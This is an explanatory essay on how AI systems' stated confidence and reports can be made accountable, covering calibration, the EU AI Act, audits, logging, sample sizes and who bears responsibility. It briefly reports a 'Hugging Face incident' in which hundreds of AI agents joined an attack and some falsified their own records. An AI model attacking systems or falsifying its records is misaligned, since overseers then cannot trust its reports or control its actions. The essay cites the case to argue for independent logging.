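| Analysis agents' summaries | Varies with the task | Redoing part of the work |
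| Reasoning traces after the incident | No fixed meaning | Actions and other records, partly falsified |

AlphaFold does one narrow task, and a confidence score of 90 refers to the same measurement for every protein. Experimenters had already solved many thousands of structures, so DeepMind could train the score on known outcomes and test it on new ones without AlphaFold having to understand itself. Other scientists could then repeat the test and find where the score fails.

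An outside check helps only if someone uses it. Court records are at least as reliable as crystallography, and the lawyers in Mata v. Avianca could have consulted them in minutes. Even a good confidence score adds little when a check is that quick, but it is very valuable to a biologist who might need months to check a prediction by crystallography. The score has that value because researchers had already done a great many checks.

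A supplier could copy part of this approach for the manager's contract assistant. It would define the confidence figure as the chance that an experienced lawyer who read the whole contract would agree that the firm can leave by a given date. It could then test the figure on several hundred contracts that lawyers had already reviewed. The result would apply only to that question and that kind of contract.

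### What case reports cannot show about frequency

Charlotin's count grew by half in less than five months. Lawyers may have used AI more, opponents and judges may have become better at spotting fakes, or Charlotin may have found more of the decisions. The count alone is not enough to tell these explanations apart. It also leaves out every fake citation that no court noticed or mentioned, and Charlotin points out that the full number is necessarily larger.

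The count also has no denominator, which would be the total number of court filings that AI helped to write. If that total were 100,000, 2,184 cases would be about 2% of it, but if it were ten million, they would be about 0.02%. The database also excludes lawyers who asked a chatbot whether a genuine case was real, received a correct yes and carried on. Without them, nobody can work out how often such an assurance is right.

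Tests with a fixed set of questions can measure how often a tool gives hallucinated answers, but not how often those errors reach legal filings. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) cites Magesh and colleagues (2025), who found that legal research tools gave hallucinated answers 17% to 33% of the time. These tools search a collection of documents before they answer, which should reduce hallucinations. A lawyer who reads the cited cases would remove many of the remaining errors before filing.

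Rates from the Hugging Face incident also need careful interpretation. Of the 533 agents active on the message board for at least four hours before the attack began, more than 90% took part. But OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, and only about 1,200 used the board. The roughly 700 attackers were therefore at most about 3.5% of all the agents. The higher rate applies to agents that had already found one another, many after receiving impossible tasks, so it would poorly predict how an agent working alone on an ordinary task would behave.

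Estimating how often a system's reports mislead people requires checking every answer in a random sample of ordinary answers, including those that nobody complained about. If the supplier checked 300 of the assistant's high-confidence answers this way and found 30 wrong, the error rate would probably be between 7% and 14%. The supplier could not calculate this rate from 30 customer complaints alone.

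## Laws, standards and records that would make the reports accountable

A supplier that has checked 300 of its assistant's answers knows roughly how often the high-confidence ones are wrong. The supplier's obligations under laws, standards or contracts determine whether the manager sees that figure and what happens if it is bad.

Cranefield and Oren draw on a history that traces accountability to two old practices. Elected officials in ancient Athens had to justify their conduct to a public assembly ten times a year and win a vote of confidence, so a persuasive speech could keep them in office. Estate stewards had to keep accounts that an auditor could check against clear standards. An assistant's explanation of its answer is closer to the official's speech, while its stated confidence is closer to the steward's accounts, provided someone keeps a record of it.

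### What the EU AI Act requires

The EU AI Act places its heaviest duties on "high-risk" systems, such as those used in employment, education, credit assessment and law enforcement. Article 13 requires these systems to be transparent enough for deployers, the organisations that use them, to "interpret a system's output and use it appropriately" (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *Article 13*). Each system must come with instructions for use that state its level of accuracy and the metrics used to measure it (European Commission, *Article 13*). Article 15 requires an appropriate level of accuracy throughout the system's life, and repeats that the supplier must state it in the instructions.

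Article 14 requires the supplier to design the system so that the people overseeing it can stay aware of the tendency to rely too much on its output, and can disregard or override that output. Awareness may not be enough, since some displays of uncertainty tested on people made them more cautious without helping them tell right advice from wrong.

None of these three articles requires a system to state its confidence in each answer. An accuracy of 92% in the instructions describes all the answers together, so it cannot help anyone decide which ones to check. A supplier may add a confidence figure to help deployers interpret the output, but the Act sets no standard of calibration for it. The one indirect constraint is Article 13's requirement that the instructions be correct and clear. A supplier could arguably breach it by describing a 90% confidence figure as a nine-in-ten chance of being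 right when it is not. Other articles require automatic logs and monitoring after sale, but not a check of each stated confidence against whether the answer was right.

The Act covers so many technologies and uses that general criteria are hard to write. CERRE's *Effective Implementation of Requirements for High Risk AI Systems* (2025) calls this a central challenge and proposes that regulators set the main categories of information at the general level. A metric that suits credit scoring may be useless for an exam-marking system, so some of the detail has to be specific to each field.

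These duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that an amending regulation took effect on 27 July. Leaseurope's *New application dates high risk AI system rules* gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems and 2 August 2028 for those built into products. The manager's contract assistant would probably not count as high-risk, so the contract with the supplier matters more to that manager than the Act.

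### Transparency levels and outside auditors

IEEE 7001-2021, a standard for autonomous systems from the engineering association IEEE, defines levels of transparency that a tester can check. It sets separate levels for users, the general public, safety certifiers, accident investigators, and lawyers or expert witnesses, because each group needs different information.

| Level | What the user gets |
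|---|---|
| 0 | Nothing |
| 1 | Written information on how the system works, with examples of its expected behaviour |
| 2 | The same information in an interactive form, such as a simulation |
| 3 | A brief explanation, on request, of what the system has just done |
| 4 | An explanation, on request, of what it would do in a given situation |
| 5 | A continuous explanation that adapts to the user's needs |

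A customer could write "level 3 for users" into a purchase contract, and a tester could check that the assistant meets it by asking the assistant to explain its last answer. But the assistant could pass this test with an explanation that cites clause 14 and omits the leading question that decided the answer. The levels specify what information a person can obtain, but not whether that information is faithful or accurate.

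Auditors could compare an assistant's reports with outcomes, and Illinois's SB 315 sets requirements for auditors from 2028. How much an audit helps the assistant's users depends on what it covers. An auditor may confirm that a company followed its own written safety procedures without checking how often answers marked 90% are correct. That check requires a record of the percentages and outcomes, which the supplier has to start keeping before the audit begins.

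### Keeping a record that others can check

Pan and colleagues say that a claim about reliability is meaningful only with a definition of failure, a description of the operating conditions, and documented evidence. For the contract assistant, a failure could again be an answer that an experienced lawyer would reject, and the conditions could be English-language supplier contracts under one country's law.

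The evidence starts with a log kept by a program outside the assistant. For every answer, the program records the question, the answer, the stated confidence, the time, and the version of the model, its instructions and its tools. It records these before anyone knows whether the answer is right, so that nobody can revise the stated confidence afterwards. A copy should go to the customer or a third party. Some of the agents in the Hugging Face incident falsified entries in their own records, which is a good reason not to let a system keep the only record of what it did.

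The supplier and the customer then agree on who will judge the outcomes. Two lawyers might read each contract without seeing the assistant's answer or its confidence, and a third could settle disagreements. If the parties choose the judge after seeing the results, each will prefer a judge who favours its case.

Next, someone other than the supplier draws a random sample from the whole log, including answers that nobody questioned. The lawyers judge the sample, and the supplier publishes a table of results for each type of task and each version of the system. The table should show how many questions the assistant answered, how many it declined, how many answers the lawyers judged, what share were right at each level of confidence, and the Brier score. Pan and colleagues want public registries to record how much each system is used, so that failure counts can be converted to rates.

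The last step is to set a consequence for inaccurate figures. The contract might require the supplier to correct the figures and pay for the extra checking if answers marked 90% are right less than 85% of the time. Without such a term, the manager has better information but no more power over the supplier than before.

### How many cases to judge

The number of cases depends on the claim and on the precision that the parties want. If the true share of right answers is *p*, the number needed to estimate it to within a margin *d*, with 95% confidence, is about

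*n* = 1.96² × *p*(1 − *p*) / *d*².

For a claim of 90% and a margin of three percentage points, this is 3.84 × 0.09 / 0.0009, or about 384.

| Claimed accuracy | Margin (points) | Cases to judge |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 3 | about 384 |
| 90% | 1.5 | about 1,540 |
| 95% | 2 | about 456 |
| 99% | 0.5 | about 1,520 |

Halving the margin of error requires checking four times as many answers. Testing the 99% claim takes many cases because errors are so rare that even 1,520 answers should contain only about 15. With so few errors, the formula is only approximate. If the lawyers found 15, a more exact calculation would put the true accuracy between about 98.4% and 99.4%.

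Each number in the table applies to one level of confidence, one type of task and one version of the system. An assistant that uses five levels of confidence on four types of contract has 20 combinations, so judging 384 cases for each would mean judging 7,680 in total. Few customers could pay for that. Customers could instead pool their records, or closely examine only the levels of confidence at which they intend to act on an answer without checking it.

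Lawyers need to check far fewer answers to expose a large exaggeration than a small one. Suppose that answers marked 90% are right only 80% of the time, and the lawyers judge 70 of them. If the 90% figure were true, they would expect seven errors, and the chance of finding 12 or more would be below 5%. At a true accuracy of 80%, that chance is about three in four. A small firm can therefore catch a badly overconfident assistant with a few days of a lawyer's time, but it cannot confirm that a good assistant's percentages are accurate to within three points.

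### Selective checking, updates and gaming

People tend to check the answers that look wrong, which can make an assistant seem less accurate than it is. Suppose an assistant gives 1,000 answers at 90% confidence and 100 are wrong. A manager has a lawyer read the 200 that seem odd, and the lawyer finds 60 errors. Accuracy among the checked answers is 70%, compared with 90% overall. A supplier that picked its own examples could make the assistant seem more accurate than it is.

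The manager can keep checking the suspicious answers. If the lawyer also reads 100 drawn at random from the other 800 and finds five errors, each of those represents eight errors, so the group has an estimated 40. Adding the 60 found among the suspicious answers brings the estimated total to 100, or 10% of all answers. The calculation works only if the log records why each answer was checked.

Pan and colleagues hold that any change to the model, prompt, tools or workflow may invalidate the earlier evidence, so the supplier should document the change and retest the parts it affects. If the supplier updates the assistant every month and the lawyers can judge 100 cases a month, no version will reach 384 cases, and the estimate for each version will have a margin of about six points. The supplier can reduce the judging needed by running each new version on contracts that the lawyers have already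 judged. Those contracts have to stay secret, and the lawyers need to replace some of them regularly, or the supplier may tune the assistant to them.

The terms of the contract can also encourage gaming. If the supplier owes $4 for every wrong answer marked 90% or higher and nothing for the rest, it can avoid paying by marking every answer 89%. A fee tied to the Brier score avoids this problem, because an honest figure gives the best expected score. But it only weakly discourages small misstatements. Marking an answer 89% when its true chance of being right is 95% worsens the expected score by only 0.06², or 0.0036.

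A supplier can meet an accuracy target by attracting easier questions instead of improving its assistant. If the assistant is right 99% of the time on plainly worded contracts and 81% on vague ones, an equal mixture gives 90%. A customer with only vague contracts would see nearly twice as many errors as that average implies. The supplier can also meet the target if the assistant declines hard questions. Research that Cranefield and Oren cite found that people who expect to answer for their decisions become more cautious and take fewer risks, and a supplier facing penalties may make its product behave the same way. Publishing results by task and the share of questions declined would reveal both tactics.

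Even honest judges make mistakes, which limits how precisely a record can show an assistant's accuracy. If the lawyers judge 2% of cases wrongly at random, an assistant that is right 99% of the time will appear to be right only about 97% of the time (0.99 × 0.98 + 0.01 × 0.02). Judging more cases will not remove that error, so a dispute over half a percentage point would be about the lawyers' mistakes.

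Some advice has no outcome that anyone can judge. If the manager asks whether leaving the contract is a wise commercial move, and the firm leaves, nobody will see what would have happened had it stayed. *Reliable AI Needs to Externalize Implicit Knowledge*, a position paper by Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), addresses the related problem that a system's habits of reasoning, unlike a quotation, have no source to check them against. It proposes storing such reasoning as "Knowledge Objects", each with a claim, its evidence, the limits of its scope, and a record of who validated it. A lawyer could approve the rule that "thirty days" means calendar days unless the contract says otherwise, and later users would see the approval.

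This would help the manager know whom to ask about a rule. But an approval records a person's opinion, and many people can approve the same mistake. For questions with no outcome to check, the supplier should not present a percentage as though someone had tested it.

### Delegation by track record

A firm with a good record of past answers could use it to decide how much authority to give the assistant. Dixon (2026), in *Adaptive AI Delegation under Uncertainty*, simulates such a policy for investment decisions. At each step the AI system recommends a portfolio, and so does an independently validated fallback method. The firm carries out a mixture:

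decision = *α* × AI recommendation + (1 − *α*) × fallback recommendation.

The policy chooses the share *α* using the system's past reliability and a risk measure that rises when the firm's beliefs about the market are uncertain, have changed abruptly, or point to large losses. The table shows average yearly growth over 500 simulated runs of each kind of AI system.

| Simulated AI system | Fallback alone | AI alone | Mixture chosen by the policy |
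|---|---|---|---|
| Poor | 2.0% | −0.4% | 1.3% |
| Fragile, then failing | 5.3% | −2.5% | 5.6% |
| Improving | 4.1% | 7.5% | 5.0% |
| "Perfect" | 4.7% | 8.9% | 6.1% |

The policy cut the average worst fall in value from 34.8% to 12.5% with the fragile system, but it reduced annual growth by almost three percentage points with the best system.

When Dixon varied the system's reported confidence and held everything else fixed, the share *α* did not change. This result follows from the design, because the formula for the firm's reward does not contain reported confidence. By the accompanying theorem, a change in confidence alone has no effect if every quantity that matters stays the same. Dixon acknowledges that confidence could matter if it altered the firm's beliefs or its view of the system's reliability.

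The policy does use another kind of confidence, the probabilities that the system supplies for the possible states of the market. The firm uses these to update its beliefs. If the probabilities are overconfident, the firm's beliefs will usually look more certain than they should, which lowers the measured risk and favours more delegation. Ignoring the separate confidence score therefore does not protect the firm from an overconfident system.

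The simulation also does not show that track record alone is a better guide than stated confidence. Dixon compared six policies on a measure that rewards value and penalises risky delegation. The full policy had an average rank of 1.25. A rule that delegated when stated confidence passed a threshold averaged 4.25, and a rule that used only past reliability averaged 5.25, the same as giving the system a fixed share. The full policy had an advantage because Dixon built it to maximise the objective used to score all six.

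The results support combining a track record with current evidence and the cost of an error, at least in markets like the simulated ones. Contracts differ from those markets in two ways. An investor sees a return after every period, while the manager may wait months for an outcome or never learn it. An investor can also follow the AI system's advice for only part of a portfolio, while a firm must either give notice to leave or not. The manager would have to use the record to decide which answers to accept and which to send to a lawyer.

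### Who owns the result

Workers who use these systems mostly say that a person remains answerable. In *What Makes a Great Co-Worker in an AI-Native Workplace?*, Choudhuri, Meijer and colleagues (2026) interviewed 22 Microsoft employees and surveyed 1,534. The interviewees treated accountability as impossible to delegate, a view the researchers summarize as "AI could do the work; a human still owned the result." In the survey, 732 people rated the qualities they wanted in a human colleague and 802 rated the same qualities for AI. Those rating human colleagues gave more importance to owning accountability. In 59% of the explanations about AI for a group of qualities centred on ownership and perseverance, respondents said that accountability had to stay with people.

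The same employees wanted more openness from AI than from colleagues on seven of the 11 qualities concerned with transparency and principle. They wanted this mostly to catch errors, by seeing what an output was based on and how uncertain it was. The percentages may not hold elsewhere, because Choudhuri and colleagues measured stated preferences at one company that sells AI, and about one in ten of the people invited responded.

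Smaller studies in other settings had similar findings. Murali Rani, Berntsson Svensson and Feldt (2025) interviewed ten software practitioners for *Bridging the Socio-Emotional Gap*, and the practitioners wanted people to keep the final decision. One thought that a stated confidence would help beginners most, since experienced engineers can find errors themselves and prefer to check. *Making Generative AI Workable at Work* (2026) found that workers in small Kenyan and Nigerian businesses did what it calls "release work" before an AI draft went to a client. They verified claims, reconstructed where the material came from, and did not use AI for some tasks.

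A person who accepts responsibility in principle may not feel it when something goes wrong. In *The Interviewer's Perspective* (2026), a study of interviewers who received suggested questions from an AI system, one participant said any question he asked was his own responsibility because "I'm the one choosing to ask." But he also said he would feel "less guilty" if a suggested question backfired.

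The opposite danger is that a firm will blame whoever approved an answer for an error that person could not have detected. The researcher Madeleine Clare Elish called this position a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash. One of the Microsoft interviewees described the prospect of an AI system making decisions that were theirs to make, "and then I am responsible and have to clean up the mess". *Ownership in AI-Assisted Everyday Tasks* (2026) observes that AI already lets people produce work they cannot fully evaluate or explain. *When No One Owns the Judgment* (2026) describes responsibility without ownership in peer review, and argues for naming the judgments that need a clear human owner and letting people challenge and correct the AI's part in them.

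This worry does not excuse everyone who relies on a system. The lawyers in Mata v. Avianca, for example, could have looked up the invented cases in minutes. The worry is much stronger when an employer gives one person 200 contracts to approve in a day, because a signature then doesn't show that the person checked the contract. The AI Act partly addresses this by requiring deployers of high-risk systems to give overseers the necessary competence, training, authority and support, but these help little if overseers don't have time to read what they approve.

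The record described above would make blame fairer because it would show what each party knew. Suppose the firm's rule is to check every answer marked below 75%, and the assistant gives a wrong answer. If the answer was marked 60% and the manager skipped the check, the manager should be held responsible. If it was marked 95% but such answers are right only 80% of the time, the supplier should be. If the published record had already shown that problem and the director kept the rule anyway, the director should bear much of the responsibility. If answers marked 95% are right 95% of the time, the error is one the firm chose to accept when it adopted the rule, and punishing the manager would be wrong.
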